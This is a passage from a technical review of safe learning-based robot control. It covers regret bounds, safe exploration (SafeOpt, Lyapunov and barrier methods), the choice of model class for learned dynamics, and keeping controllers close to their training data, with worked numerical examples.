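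They measure performance by regret, the total extra cost compared with the best safe linear controller for a known model. Regret after T steps grows at most like T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The bound on the average extra cost per step therefore shrinks like T^(−1/3), so halving it takes a run eight times as long. Their theory covers a robot that starts near its target, and their example is a drone that holds its position in the wind rather than one that has to fly there first.

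Without limits on states and commands, the best possible rate is √T, at which a run only four times as long halves the average extra cost. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, April 2026) proves that a robot can also reach this rate with limits, if each limit has to hold only with a stated probability at each step. The algorithm first computes the lowest-cost behaviour that the data do not rule out. It then blends this with a controller already known to be safe until the blend meets the limits even under pessimistic error bounds.

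The weaker guarantee makes the result possible for Gaussian disturbances, which have no maximum size, so no limit can be guaranteed to hold always. It also makes the limits easy to calculate. If a robot's deviation is Gaussian with mean zero and must stay below 1 m with 99% probability, its standard deviation can be at most 1/2.33 = 0.43 m. For limits that must always hold, Hutchinson and colleagues report the √T rate only for systems with one state variable and one command (Schiffer and Janson, 2025). In several dimensions, the strongest rate they cite is T^(2/3).

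### Growing a safe set

Few robots are linear over their whole range. For other systems, the usual approach is to start with something known to be safe and test its immediate surroundings. The SafeOpt algorithm of Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause (2015) does this for adjustable settings, such as a controller's gains. Each trial run with a setting a returns a score, and a score below a threshold h counts as unsafe. If the score has the Lipschitz constant L, and l(a) is the lower end of the confidence interval at a tested setting, then another setting a′ is safe when

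l(a) − L |a − a′| ≥ h

If the threshold is 0, L is 2 and the lower bound at a gain of 1.0 is 0.6, then every gain from 0.7 to 1.3 is safe. If a test at 1.3 gives a lower bound of 0.4, the safe range extends to 1.5. SafeOpt considers the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe range if tested, and it picks the one with the widest confidence interval. If its error bounds are valid, which is disputed, then with the stated probability it never tests an unsafe setting. It eventually finds a nearly optimal setting among those it can reach safely.

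Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause applied SafeOpt to a real quadrotor in 2016. They started with a controller that was safe but performed poorly, and the algorithm improved the controller's settings from flight to flight without human intervention.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta, Schoellig and Krause, 2017) applies safe exploration to a robot's states instead of its controller settings. The method uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If every step lowers V throughout the region where V(x) ≤ c, a robot that starts in the region stays there and approaches the target. A Gaussian process gives a range of possible next states for each state on a grid. The algorithm checks that V falls even in the worst case, with a margin for the gaps in the grid, and selects the largest c for which the whole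 region passes. It then takes a measurement at the most uncertain combination of state and command in the region, considering only those that keep the robot inside. The new measurement narrows the error bound, so a larger c may pass next time. In simulation, the method improved a neural-network controller for an inverted pendulum without letting the pendulum fall. The grid makes the method hard to use on robots with many state variables.

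*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) applies the idea to systems with random disturbances of unknown size. The robot repeats each control many times to estimate where the disturbances might take it. The algorithm jointly learns the distribution of the state over time, the probability of staying safe and the probability of ending where somebody can reset the robot. It considers only new controls whose lower confidence bounds on both probabilities are high enough, and tries the most uncertain of these.

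For smooth enough systems, the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to η⁻³, where η is the uncertainty at which exploration stops. The proof also requires about N³ repetitions per control over N rounds. Halving η while keeping the guarantee can therefore require eight times as many rounds and 512 times as many repetitions per control. These are worst-case figures, and a real system may need far fewer runs, but collecting that much data on a physical robot would be impractical. Brogat-Motte and colleagues also do not establish how large the final safe set will be.

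### Exploring when the filter fails

These methods all explore while the robot still has a command that it can certify. Capone and colleagues address the case where it has none. Their filter limits how fast a barrier function may fall, and it calculates lower and upper bounds on the function's rate of change under each command. The filter works normally as long as some command meets the limit even at its lower bound. When none does, the robot applies the command with the highest upper bound for one sampling interval, measures the result, updates the model and checks again.

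Suppose the barrier value may fall by at most 0.2 per second. The model predicts that coasting will lower it by 0.4 to 0.6 per second. The robot has hardly any data on braking, so the predicted rate of change for braking ranges from −1 to +1 per second. Neither command is guaranteed to stay within the limit, so the method picks braking because its best case is better. If the value then rises at 0.8 per second, braking is the safe command the filter needed. If it falls at 0.8 per second, it drops by only 0.0008 over a one-millisecond sampling interval, and the robot learns not to brake in that state. With fast enough sampling, the robot resolves its uncertainty before it uses up its safety margin.

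The theorem doesn't require a backup controller, but it does require a known barrier function. At every state, some command must also satisfy the barrier condition with a margin to spare, so a safe command always exists and the robot only has to find it. The designer must supply a limit on how fast the state can change and a bound on how complex the unknown dynamics are, and the robot must start well inside the safe set. The barrier function is the hardest of these to obtain for an unfamiliar robot. If it is wrong, as in the wet-ground example, no choice of command can correct the error.

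Capone and colleagues tested the method on the simulated car that Castañeda and colleagues had used, this time without stopping the run whenever the filter became infeasible. The model started with no knowledge of the dynamics apart from ten data points that set its smoothness. The car never broke its distance limit. It explored often for about six seconds, after which the filter stayed feasible. A simulated quadrotor needed about two seconds. Both simulations took 100,000 measurements a second. At lower rates some runs failed, although fewer than when the robot explored with random commands. Ordinary robot hardware can't measure accelerations at that rate and update a Gaussian process between measurements, so the method's practical value depends on how well it works with slower sampling.

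### The safe starting point

A fair objection to safe exploration is that it assumes some of the safety it is meant to provide, since every method above starts from existing knowledge.

| Method | Known before learning starts |
|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | A rough linear model and a bound on its error |
| Li and colleagues | The same, with an error small enough that one controller stabilises every possible system |
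| Hutchinson and colleagues | A stable linear controller that meets the limits with room to spare |
| SafeOpt | At least one safe setting and a bound on smoothness |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) | A safe controller near the target, a Lyapunov function and a bound on smoothness |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | A safe control that also allows a reset |
| Capone and colleagues | A barrier function with a margin, and bounds on speed and complexity |

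Dean and colleagues reply that nobody could guarantee safety without prior knowledge of the dynamics. If so, the objection applies to every approach. The starting knowledge can also be crude, since it only has to keep the robot safe while the robot collects data to improve it. A manufacturer usually has a cautious controller that works at low speed, and the quadrotor experiment began with roughly that.

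That reply is convincing for a new robot in a familiar setting. It is weaker after the environment changes, because a controller that was safe with an empty gripper may not be safe with a heavy payload. If so, exploration has no safe controller to start from. Like the standard deviation of a Gaussian process, the ρ-gap does not measure whether old data are still accurate, so it cannot be used to detect the problem. The linear methods above also assume that A and B stay fixed.

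### Data outside the safe set

Safe exploration also cannot collect some useful data. In the SafeOpt example, if gains between 1.6 and 2.0 are unsafe and gains above 2.0 are excellent, the algorithm stops short of 1.6 and never discovers the better range. To recover from slips, a legged robot may need data that it can collect only by slipping.

One answer is that a robot does not need data from places it will never go. The ρ-gap makes this precise by requiring dense data only where the stability proof depends on them. Castañeda and colleagues likewise needed low uncertainty in just one safe direction of command. This keeps the robot safe but sacrifices some performance. Dean and colleagues find the same tradeoff in the linear case. If the best controller runs right up to a limit, any remaining model error forces the robot to stay further from that limit and perform worse.

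Engineers can also change the limits during collection. The braking robot could not certify any command close to the wall. In an empty hall with 10 m of clear floor, it can drive at 3 m/s, brake hard and collect the measurements it lacked. Those measurements make the filter feasible back in the narrow space, provided the floor is the same. This works when the danger comes from the surroundings. If the motion itself is dangerous, for example because the robot could fall, a tether or a padded floor can reduce the damage, but a tether also changes the dynamics the robot is learning.

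### Small systems and simulations

The experimental evidence is limited. Dean and colleagues and Lederer and colleagues simulated systems with two state variables, Brogat-Motte and colleagues simulated a point moving in a plane, and Berkenkamp and colleagues simulated a pendulum in their 2017 work. Most of these demonstrations check that the results agree with a theorem. They provide little evidence about how the methods would handle delayed sensors, flexible joints or a state that the robot must estimate from camera images.

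There are hardware results for robots that had little to learn. SafeOpt tuned a few settings of a real quadrotor, and Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor learned to fly vertically near the floor inside a computed safe set. Defenders of this approach can point out that these tasks are useful, and that a robot with a good prior model often has only a few unknowns left to learn.

The number of unknowns matters more here than the size of the robot. In the error bound of Dean and colleagues, n + d is 16 for a quadrotor with twelve state variables and four commands, and 3 for their two-state example. Other things being equal, the quadrotor needs a little over five times as many time steps for the same accuracy. On a grid with ten values per variable, going from two state variables to twelve multiplies the number of points by 10¹⁰. The number of time steps grows much more slowly than the grid because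 the bound assumes linear dynamics, and careful exploration could not make up the difference without that assumption.

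## The case for choosing a narrower function class

Dean and colleagues' method assumes linear dynamics, so the amount of data it needs grows slowly with the number of unknowns. Researchers who favour a narrower function class generalise from cases like this, arguing that when data are scarce, the designer should allow only functions that physics or smoothness makes plausible. The robot then needs fewer measurements to identify the right function, and the resulting model is simple enough to prove things about. However, if the true dynamics lie outside the class, the model will have a systematic error that remains however much data the robot collects.

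### One measurement on a wet floor

In the braking example, the robot's brakes nominally slow it by 3 m/s², and water on the floor reduces this by 1.2 m/s². Suppose the robot brakes once at 0.5 m/s, where a mistake does little harm, and measures the loss to within 0.1 m/s². With a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, the loss at 3 m/s could still be as large as 1.2 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.55 m/s². That leaves 0.45 m/s² of braking and a certified stopping distance of 10 m. If the designer instead assumes that water causes the same loss at every speed, the loss at 3 m/s is at most 1.3 m/s². One low-speed test is then enough to certify a stopping distance of 2.65 m from 3 m/s, close to the true distance of 2.5 m.

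If the assumption is slightly wrong and the loss grows by 0.2 m/s² for each extra metre per second, the loss is still 1.2 m/s² at 0.5 m/s but 1.7 m/s² at 3 m/s. The robot then needs 3.03 m to stop, so the certificate of 2.65 m fails. The Lipschitz bound still holds, because the slope of 0.2 is below its limit of 0.5. Repeating the test at 0.5 m/s doesn't help. If each reading has a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s², the mean of a hundred readings has a standard error of 0.005 m/s², but the prediction at 3 m/s is still off by 0.5 m/s².

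A wider class that lets the loss be any straight line would capture the slope. But with readings at 0.5 and 1 m/s, an error of 0.1 in each can shift the prediction at 3 m/s by 0.9, barely less than the 1.1 that the Lipschitz bound allows from the same readings.

The trade-off also has an average form. For least squares with p coefficients, N samples and independent noise of variance σ², the mean squared error at the sampled points is

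(systematic error)² + pσ²/N

When σ = 0.5, a model with 2 coefficients and a typical systematic error of 0.1 has a lower average error than a model with 50 coefficients and no systematic error until N reaches 1,200, which is two minutes of driving at ten samples a second. After that, the wider model has the lower average error. But these averages only cover states like those in the data. A safety guarantee also covers states the robot has yet to visit, where the systematic error can be much larger.

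### Four kinds of model

Schoellig and colleagues compare the main function classes by what the designer must know beforehand and what each class provides in return. The basis functions in the table below are fixed functions of state and command, such as the square of the speed, that the designer picks. The learner only finds how much of each to add to the known part of the dynamics.

| Model | What the designer supplies | Data it needs | Cost of fitting N samples | Error bound |
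|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | A linear structure, or basis functions | At least enough informative samples to separate the coefficients | Grows like N | A limit on the error of the coefficients |
| Bayesian linear regression | Basis functions, a prior distribution for the coefficients and a noise model | Similar, but the prior can stand in for some missing data | Grows like N | A probability distribution for each prediction; overconfident if the basis is wrong |
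| Gaussian process | A prior mean, a similarity function (kernel) and a noise model | Enough to cover the region of use | Grows like N³ | A probability distribution that usually widens away from the data |
| Neural network | An architecture, optionally with physical structure or a Lipschitz limit | Usually the most | Repeated passes through the data | Fixed bounds from properties such as the Lipschitz limit, or approximate probabilities |

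Even the narrowest function class does not guarantee quick learning. Schoellig and colleagues note that learning some linear systems takes exponentially many samples in the worst case.

The warning about Bayesian linear regression follows from its formula for uncertainty. If Σ₀ is the covariance of the coefficients before any data, σ² the noise variance and M the matrix of basis-function values at the samples, then the covariance Σ afterwards satisfies

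Σ⁻¹ = Σ₀⁻¹ + MMᵀ/σ²

Each informative sample reduces the uncertainty in the model's coefficients, whether or not the model fits well, because the formula does not account for the possibility that the basis is wrong.

In a small example from the tutorial, the task is to learn the height of terrain shaped like a regular wave from noisy measurements with a gap in the middle. Schoellig and colleagues got accurate predictions and narrow error bands across the gap when they used periodic basis functions that matched the wave. A Gaussian process with well-tuned settings gave wider bands there. The wrong basis functions or kernel settings led to biased predictions and bands that were too narrow. The Gaussian process therefore also relies on assumptions, though they are weaker and are expressed through its kernel.

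Wide uncertainty bands reduce performance. In a companion simulation, a controller used the Gaussian process to plan a car's drive across the same terrain under a speed limit. When the controller ignored the model's uncertainty, the car exceeded the limit. Adding a margin of two standard deviations resolved the violations but worsened performance, and measurements from inside the gap recovered part of the loss. A correct narrow function class would have made those extra measurements unnecessary.

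Computing time matters because a predictive controller queries its model for every step of every plan it considers. Doubling the number of samples, N, doubles the work of fitting a linear model but multiplies the work of fitting a Gaussian process by eight. After fitting, the linear model's prediction time doesn't depend on N, whereas a Gaussian process takes time proportional to N² to compute each standard deviation. Approximations can reduce this time, but they introduce further choices.

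### Learning fast and forgetting slowly

McKinnon and Schoellig took the narrow option for their 900 kg vehicle. Their model of how it responds to speed and turn commands has two coefficients for each:

acceleration = w₁ × commanded speed + w₂ × actual speed + noise

If w₁ is 2 and w₂ is −2, a vehicle moving at 1 m/s accelerates at 2 m/s² when it receives a command of 2 m/s. The equation for the turn rate has the same form. A heavy load or a weak motor changes the coefficients, but the researchers assume that the form of the equation stays the same. Bayesian linear regression then learns a distribution for the coefficients and another for the noise variance.

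The fast part of the method updates these distributions ten times a second with the newest measurement. It then rescales them so that everything learned so far counts as 100 samples. Each step multiplies the influence of an old measurement by 100/101, so that influence halves about every seven seconds.

The slow part keeps the data from all earlier runs, indexed by position along the path. At each step, it fits a separate model to each earlier run's data from the stretch the vehicle has just covered, and checks that model against the last three seconds of driving. It rejects runs whose model would have been overconfident and weights the others by how well they explain the recent measurements. The controller then uses the weighted data from the stretch just ahead. If the vehicle has crossed the same gravel before with a similar load, the model already accounts for the gravel when the vehicle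 reaches it.

Fitting only the next stretch of path also limits the systematic error, since a curved function is nearly straight over a short interval. If the second derivative is at most M, the tangent at the middle of an interval of width h is off by at most Mh²/8. Halving the interval cuts this bound to a quarter but also leaves less data for each fit.

The first test compared predictions on a 65 m path over sand, gravel and concrete. McKinnon and Schoellig loaded the vehicle with six bags of gravel in some runs and multiplied its turn commands by 0.7 or 1.2 in others. They divided each prediction error by the model's predicted standard deviation. The root mean square of these ratios should be close to 1, and a value above 2 means the model is badly overconfident. The linear model's value stayed between 0.5 and 1.5. A Gaussian process that kept retuning its settings exceeded 2 in two of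 the runs with a load and exaggerated turning.

In the next test, the vehicle drove two laps of a circle at 2 m/s, and the researchers halved its turn commands at the start of the second lap. With the slow part alone, the vehicle went far off the path on the first run because no earlier run contained the fault. With the fast part alone, it ran wide when the fault began but recovered quickly. Both parts together gave the lowest error and the fastest improvement over eight runs. On a 175 m off-road course, the vehicle averaged 1.6 m/s with the full method and reached a top speed of 2.7 m/s. Its root-mean-square sideways error was 0.25 m and its largest was 0.7 m, within the 2 m limit.

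These are good results for a heavy vehicle on rough ground, but some of the tests were easy for the model. When a test multiplies the turn command by a constant, the model can represent the change exactly by adjusting one coefficient. The formal safety margin was also thin. The controller planned to stay one predicted standard deviation inside the limit, which for Gaussian errors gives about an 84% probability of staying within the limit at each step.

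### A muddy comparison

A year later, McKinnon and Schoellig published the evidence that Brunke and colleagues cite for the importance of function class. The experiments in *Learning Probabilistic Models for Safe Predictive Control in Unknown Environments* used the same controller with three different models to drive the vehicle around a 43 m muddy track. They made three runs at each target speed, from 1.0 to 2.5 m/s in steps of 0.5. The wheels slipped more at higher speeds, so each increase also changed the dynamics.

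All three models worked at a target speed of 1.0 m/s. A Gaussian process tuned on data from 1.0 m/s failed in its third run at 1.5 m/s, and another, tuned on data from the full range of speeds, failed in its first run at 2.0 m/s. With Bayesian linear regression, the vehicle completed all twelve runs, but it averaged only 1.09 m/s in the last three, where the target was 2.5 m/s. That was barely faster than in the previous three runs, which McKinnon and Schoellig take as a sign that the controller slowed down in response to the model's uncertainty. At 1.5 m/s, the Gaussian process tuned on the full range was slightly faster than Bayesian linear regression.

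The experiment compared two complete designs, so it does not establish that linear models beat Gaussian processes in mud. The linear model learned from both the current run and earlier ones, while the Gaussian process used only 50 points from earlier runs. McKinnon and Schoellig think the Gaussian process's slow adaptation probably caused the failure at 2.0 m/s, and one that used current data might have done better. Still, function class and speed of adaptation are hard to separate in practice. The linear model can use the current run and every earlier one because adding a measurement to it takes almost no computation.

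Another advantage of Bayesian linear regression in this design is that it also learns the noise variance, so its error bars grow when its predictions are worse than expected. McKinnon and Schoellig demonstrate this with a function that combines a slow wave, which the linear model can represent, with a ripple that it cannot. They gave the models data first from a region where the ripple was slow, then from one where it was fast. The linear model's error bars widened to cover the ripple, but those of a Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters did not, because they don't depend on the measured values.

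The noise estimate could adjust to the ripple because the ripple appeared in the new samples. The tutorial's warning that a wrong basis makes Bayesian linear regression overconfident still applies when the data don't reveal the error. In the terrain example, the model was wrong inside a gap where there were no samples, and the hundred braking tests at 0.5 m/s have the same defect. Learning the noise variance therefore gives some protection against a function class that fits the data badly, but none against one that fits well until the robot goes somewhere new.

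### Structure from physics

McKinnon and Schoellig needed only four coefficients because the rest of their model came from geometry. Schoellig and colleagues list other kinds of prior structure that make learning more efficient, including dynamics that are linear in the command, polynomial dynamics and differential flatness.

A robot is differentially flat if a few chosen outputs, together with their rates of change, determine its whole state and all its commands. For a wheeled robot that does not slip sideways, the position (p, q) is enough. With dots for rates of change,

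speed = √(ṗ² + q̇²), turn rate = (ṗq̈ − q̇p̈)/(ṗ² + q̇²)

and the heading is the direction of motion. To drive around a circle of radius 2 m at 1 m/s, for example, the robot must turn at 0.5 radians per second. A designer can therefore plan a smooth path for the position and calculate the commands, instead of searching for commands that produce the path. In these coordinates the ideal robot behaves like a linear system, which opens the way to linear control methods, and the learner only has to find how the real robot departs from it. Among the work that Brunke and colleagues cite, Greeff and Schoellig (2021) combine flatness with Gaussian processes for tracking a path.

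The formulas for this structure fail at a standstill, where the turn rate becomes 0/0 and the heading is undefined. They also fail when a vehicle slides sideways in deep mud. It no longer moves in the direction it points, so the calculated heading is wrong by the angle of the slide. A learned correction can handle a small slide, but if the slide depends on something the model leaves out, such as the depth of the mud, more measurements of the same kind will not remove the error.

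### Limits on the steepness of a neural network

Some effects are too complicated to model with a few hand-picked coefficients. When a quadrotor descends towards the floor, the air under its rotors pushes it up in a way that depends on height, speed, tilt and motor speed. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict this force and had the controller cancel it. The training data for landing came from 350 seconds of flight by an expert pilot, with 250 seconds at heights from 5 cm to 1.5 m and 100 seconds of varied motion.

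They kept the network smooth with spectral normalisation. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the spectral norm σ(W) is the most by which W can stretch a vector. The activation functions between the layers do not stretch anything, so the product of the spectral norms is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. For a target constant γ and m weight matrices, training repeatedly replaces each W by

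W × γ^(1/m)/σ(W)

This network has five matrices, so with a target of 32, each would have a norm of 2. Without any restriction, norms of 3 would allow a constant of 243.

Besides preventing wild predictions, the limit on steepness helps the controller compute its commands. The predicted force depends on the motor speeds, but the controller needs the predicted force to choose the motor speeds. It therefore puts its previous command into the network, computes a new command and repeats. Each repetition multiplies the remaining error in the command by at most a fixed factor, which is proportional to the network's Lipschitz constant. At a factor of 0.5, ten repetitions reduce the error about a thousandfold. If the factor is above 1, the commands may never converge.

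The stability theorem has a form similar to the earlier tracking example, where the final error was the model error divided by the feedback gain:

final position error ≤ ε/(λ(K − Lρ))

Here ε is the largest error of the network's prediction, λ and K are feedback gains, L is the network's Lipschitz constant and ρ limits how much the command changes between steps. A steeper network cancels part of the feedback. Even so, the theorem assumes a bound ε and does not derive one from the data. If the true force has Lipschitz constant L*, the network's error at a new point z is at most

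error at the nearest sample + (L* + γ) × distance to that sample

The designer sets γ, but L* is a property of the air.

Shi and colleagues reduced the height error at landing, averaged over ten flights, from 13 cm with the ordinary controller, which left the drone hovering on a cushion of air, to zero. When the drone flew an ellipse that passed partly over a table, the height error fell from 15.3 to 2.7 cm. For this second task, the pilot collected new data and the researchers trained a new network that also took the horizontal position as an input. That network in effect contains a map of the table, which would be wrong if the table were moved.

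The researchers also tried narrower models, a rare direct test of how narrowing the function class can harm performance. A constant-force model caused large errors during take-off. A linear model reduced the height error but could not land the drone. A network without spectral normalisation, which is a broader class, sometimes produced outputs that led to a crash. The researchers found by experiment that the useful class for this task lay between these extremes.

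There is less evidence about how the networks behave outside their training data. The training flights covered vertical speeds up to 1 m/s, and for descents between 1 and 2 m/s the normalised network made much smoother predictions than the unnormalised one. Smoother predictions make a sudden extreme command less likely, but they can still be wrong. Schoellig and colleagues describe finer tools than a single Lipschitz constant, such as separate bounds on each activation function. These keep more information about the network and can make its analysis less pessimistic, but like the Lipschitz constant, they describe the network and not the force it predicts.

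### Shared features and a few coefficients

A network trained in still air will mispredict the forces in a gale. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) handles this by dividing the model into a part that stays the same in all winds and a part that changes:

force ≈ a₁φ₁(x) + a₂φ₂(x) + … + aₙφₙ(x)

A neural network computes the features φ from the drone's state, while the coefficients a depend on the wind. The network is trained on 12 minutes of flight data, with a method designed to keep information about any particular wind out of the features. In flight the network stays fixed and the controller adjusts only the coefficients, which is a small linear problem instead of a large nonlinear one. The result is a linear model whose basis functions are learned from data rather than chosen by the designer.

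In a wind tunnel with speeds up to 12.1 m/s, the drone followed its path with substantially smaller errors than leading nonlinear and adaptive controllers achieved. The controller is also exponentially stable, meaning that tracking errors shrink at a steady percentage rate until they reach a level set by the remaining disturbances. That level is low if the features can represent the new wind. Another kind of disturbance, such as a load swinging on a rope, may not be a mixture of the learned features. The controller would then settle on the best-fitting mixture and leave some of the force uncorrected.

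McKinnon and Schoellig had already criticised earlier designs of this type in 2018. Combining a complex model trained on a lot of data with a simple correction in operation allows quick adaptation, but it was not clear how to keep improving the complex model. Joshi and Chowdhary offered a partial solution in 2019 with a controller that, as Brunke and colleagues describe it, updates the last layer of a network often and the inner layers less often, so the features can also change with experience. The stability proof requires the network's modelling error to stay below a given bound, and Joshi and Chowdhary derived how many samples are enough to achieve this. This connects the guarantee to data more strongly than an assumed ε does, but it brings back the need for enough data.

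### Eighty seconds and nine hours

In two demonstrations by Brunke and colleagues, the Gaussian process for a simulated quadrotor used 80 seconds of data, while reinforcement learning on a cart-pole system used more than nine hours. This ratio of over 400 to one does not measure the benefit of a narrower function class.

The robots and tasks were different. The quadrotor's controller also started with a model that the data only had to correct, while the reinforcement learner had to learn an entire control rule from scratch. During flight, the quadrotor's controller solves an optimisation problem at every step, whereas a trained policy has done most of its computing beforehand and only has to evaluate a network.

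Even the 80-second figure needs qualification, because the samples were randomly selected from a couple of minutes of flight and Brunke and colleagues used them to tune the Gaussian process before the test. They say their results do not show that any approach is superior, although they also present the benchmark as a way to compare data needs fairly. A fair comparison would use one robot and give both methods the same inaccurate model. The reinforcement learner could be trained in a simulator built from that model, and each method could then have 80 seconds on the true system.

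Such a test would not settle how to count simulated data. Nine hours on a real cart would require supervision and cause wear and many falls, but a computer can simulate nine hours quickly and cheaply. For engineers who train very large policies in simulation, the number of samples may matter less than how closely the simulator resembles the robot.

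## The case for staying close to the training data

A narrow function class extends a model beyond its measurements only if the true dynamics belong to that class. When this can't be confirmed, another option is to keep the robot in the region the measurements cover. Researchers who do this treat the training distribution as a constraint on the controller. The constraint addresses controller-induced shift by keeping a new controller away from states where an optimiser could exploit errors in the model. The Berkeley thesis *Safe Control of Robotic Systems under Uncertainty* describes preventing distribution shift as critical to the safety of data-driven controllers.

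### Familiar commands that lead to dead ends

Checking each command against the training data does not ensure that a robot stays close to that data. The obvious design estimates the density P(x, u) of the training data at each pair of state and command, and forbids any pair with a density below a threshold c. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang et al., 2022) uses a small diagram to show the problem. A robot can choose between two commands, both above the threshold. One leads only to states where every command is rare in the data, while the other leads to states that always offer a familiar command. The rule allows both, so a controller that prefers the first will take it and later have no familiar command left. The paper compares this to a drone that flies straight because the air just ahead is clear, and is then too close to a tree to turn away.

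Planning further ahead does not solve the problem, because for any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a dataset on which it fails. For a horizon of ten steps, suppose a robot starts at 0 in a corridor marked from −10 to 10 and earns a reward for moving right. The data come from robots that either walked left and stopped at −10, or walked right and tried one of 100 random commands at 10. Each step along the corridor has a density of 1/22, and each command at mark 10 has a density of 1/2,200. A ten-step plan to the right contains only familiar steps, so the planner starts on it. After the first step, the data contain no command for turning back, so the robot cannot avoid an unfamiliar command by the eleventh step. If it had gone left, it could have kept the density at 1/22 forever.

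### The lowest density on the best path

Kang and colleagues' solution is the Lyapunov density model, a continuous function G(x, u) that is high for unfamiliar pairs of state and command. For deterministic dynamics f, it must meet two conditions:

1. For every x and u, there is a next command u′ with G(f(x, u), u′) ≤ G(x, u).
2. For every x and u, G(x, u) ≥ −log P(x, u).

The first condition resembles the one for a Lyapunov function, but it keeps the robot near the training data instead of a target state. The second condition connects G to the data, since −log P is large where data are rare.

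The main theorem concerns the level sets of G, the sets where G(x, u) ≤ −log c. If the robot starts in such a set, the first condition guarantees that at every step there is a next command that keeps it there. By the second condition, −log P never exceeds −log c, so the density never falls below c. A level set therefore works like a safe set, but it guarantees familiarity rather than safety, and a single function G provides one for every threshold c.

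Many functions meet both conditions. The least restrictive is

G(x₀, u₀) = min over u₁, u₂, … of [ max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(xₜ, uₜ) ]

Each possible future path has a point of lowest density. G describes the path on which that lowest density is as high as possible. A computer can find G by starting from −log P and repeatedly applying

G(x, u) ← max{ −log P(x, u), γ × min over u′ of G(f(x, u), u′) }

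With γ = 1 this converges to the formula above, and each pass takes one more future step into account.

Suppose turning left has a density of 0.3 and leads into a passage where the only recorded command has a density of 0.25. The passage ends in a state where no command has a density above 0.01. Turning right has a density of 0.2 and leads to a state where the robot can wait, which has a density of 0.15. With a density threshold of 0.1, G can be at most −ln 0.1 = 2.3. Before any update, G is 1.2 for left and 1.6 for right, so both are allowed and left looks better. After two rounds of updates, G is 4.6 for left and 1.9 for right, so only right is allowed.

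The result depends heavily on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues computed G for a system with two state variables that spirals outward unless a controller stops it. When the data came from random commands centred on zero, the region where the system could stay at high density was very small, because staying there required commands that were rare in the data. When the data came from a noisy stabilising controller, the region included most of the high-density states. This approach therefore benefits from recordings of competent operation, which advocates of deliberate collection consider too narrow.

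### When the constraint is itself learned

In practice, neural networks estimate both P and G from recorded transitions. For a discount γ below 1, Kang and colleagues prove that after k updates

average error in G ≤ Rε/(1 − γ) + γᵏD

Here ε is the largest average fitting error in any update, and D is the largest gap between the estimate of −log P and the exact solution for that estimate. R, called recoverability, is the largest factor by which the density can rise along any path. More updates shrink the second term but not the first.

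If R = 10, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the first term is 1. The average weights each pair by its density, so at a pair with density 0.1 the error could be as large as 10. A threshold of 0.1 then guarantees a density of only 0.1 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000005, even if the density estimate is perfect. The discount lowers this floor further at each later step. A second version of the bound avoids that decay but assumes that −log P and G nearly agree after a limited number of steps. These results show that small learning errors weaken the guarantee gradually, but they are unlikely to give an engineer a useful number.

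### The hopper that stands still

Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. A one-legged hopper had to reach a target position, a lunar lander had to land on a pad, and an insulin controller had to keep a patient's blood glucose near a set level. In each task, a planner used a learned dynamics model to choose commands. The researchers compared four versions of the planner: one with a Lyapunov density model, one with a plain density threshold, one with a limit on the disagreement among an ensemble of five dynamics models, and one with no constraint.

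The experiments used five random seeds per task. The unconstrained planner rarely succeeded. The density and ensemble constraints helped, but the Lyapunov density model earned the highest reward in all three tasks, both at each method's best threshold and in total over a range of thresholds.

The threshold sets a trade-off between familiarity and performance. With a loose threshold, the planner exploited errors in the model and the hopper fell over. With an intermediate one, the hopper hopped to the target. With a strict one, it stood still and did not complete the task. The training data included experts stopping, so standing still reliably kept the hopper in familiar states.

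Some details of the experiments limit what they show. The datasets held between 1 million and 8.5 million transitions, so the results concern distribution shift much more than data sparsity. The planner looked only one step ahead in every task, the setting where a plain density threshold is weakest. For the hopper and the lander, the researchers also manually assigned a low density to the points where a run ended early, so the constraint contained some information about failure as well as familiarity. Finding the best threshold also required trying some at which the hopper falls, which is safe only in simulation.

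### Learning the constraint from camera images

A robot with a camera does not measure its state directly. In *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) trained a network to compress each image into a few numbers, called a latent state, and learned its dynamics. They then trained a barrier function B using only recordings of safe driving. Training penalises B if it is too low at a recorded state, if it is too high at an "unsafe" state, or if a recorded command breaks the barrier condition.

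The recordings contain no unsafe states, so the method has to generate them. A second network learns which commands the demonstrator tends to give in each state. The method samples random commands and keeps the ones that this network rates as unlikely. It then uses the learned dynamics to predict the state each command would lead to one step later, and treats that state as unsafe.

In one simulation, a round robot crossed a room with an obstacle in the middle, and in another, a car drove through a corridor with four right-angled turns. The original controllers ignored obstacles and walls. The table gives the share of time spent in collision (or, for the room, outside its limits) and the total size of each filter's changes to the commands. For the density and ensemble filters, it shows results from the setting with the fewest collisions.

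| Filter | Room: collision | Room: changes | Corridor: collision | Corridor: changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Density of commands | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |

The barrier function prevented more collisions than the density filter and changed the commands less, even though the density filter had access to the true state. The corridor data was less than 40 minutes of driving. But Castañeda and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee that the robot stays in distribution, because training checks the barrier conditions only at sampled points.

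*Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) provides some evidence from a real robot arm, tested on threading a belt around two pulleys. When the latent state moved too far from the nearest expert example, the method adjusted the command to bring the predicted state closer to the expert data. Success over 40 trials rose from 55% to 75%. The dynamics model behind these corrections learned from 200 expert demonstrations and 400 additional runs from random starting poses, so the method needed data from unfamiliar states to guide the robot back to familiar ones. It corrects only small, short-term deviations.

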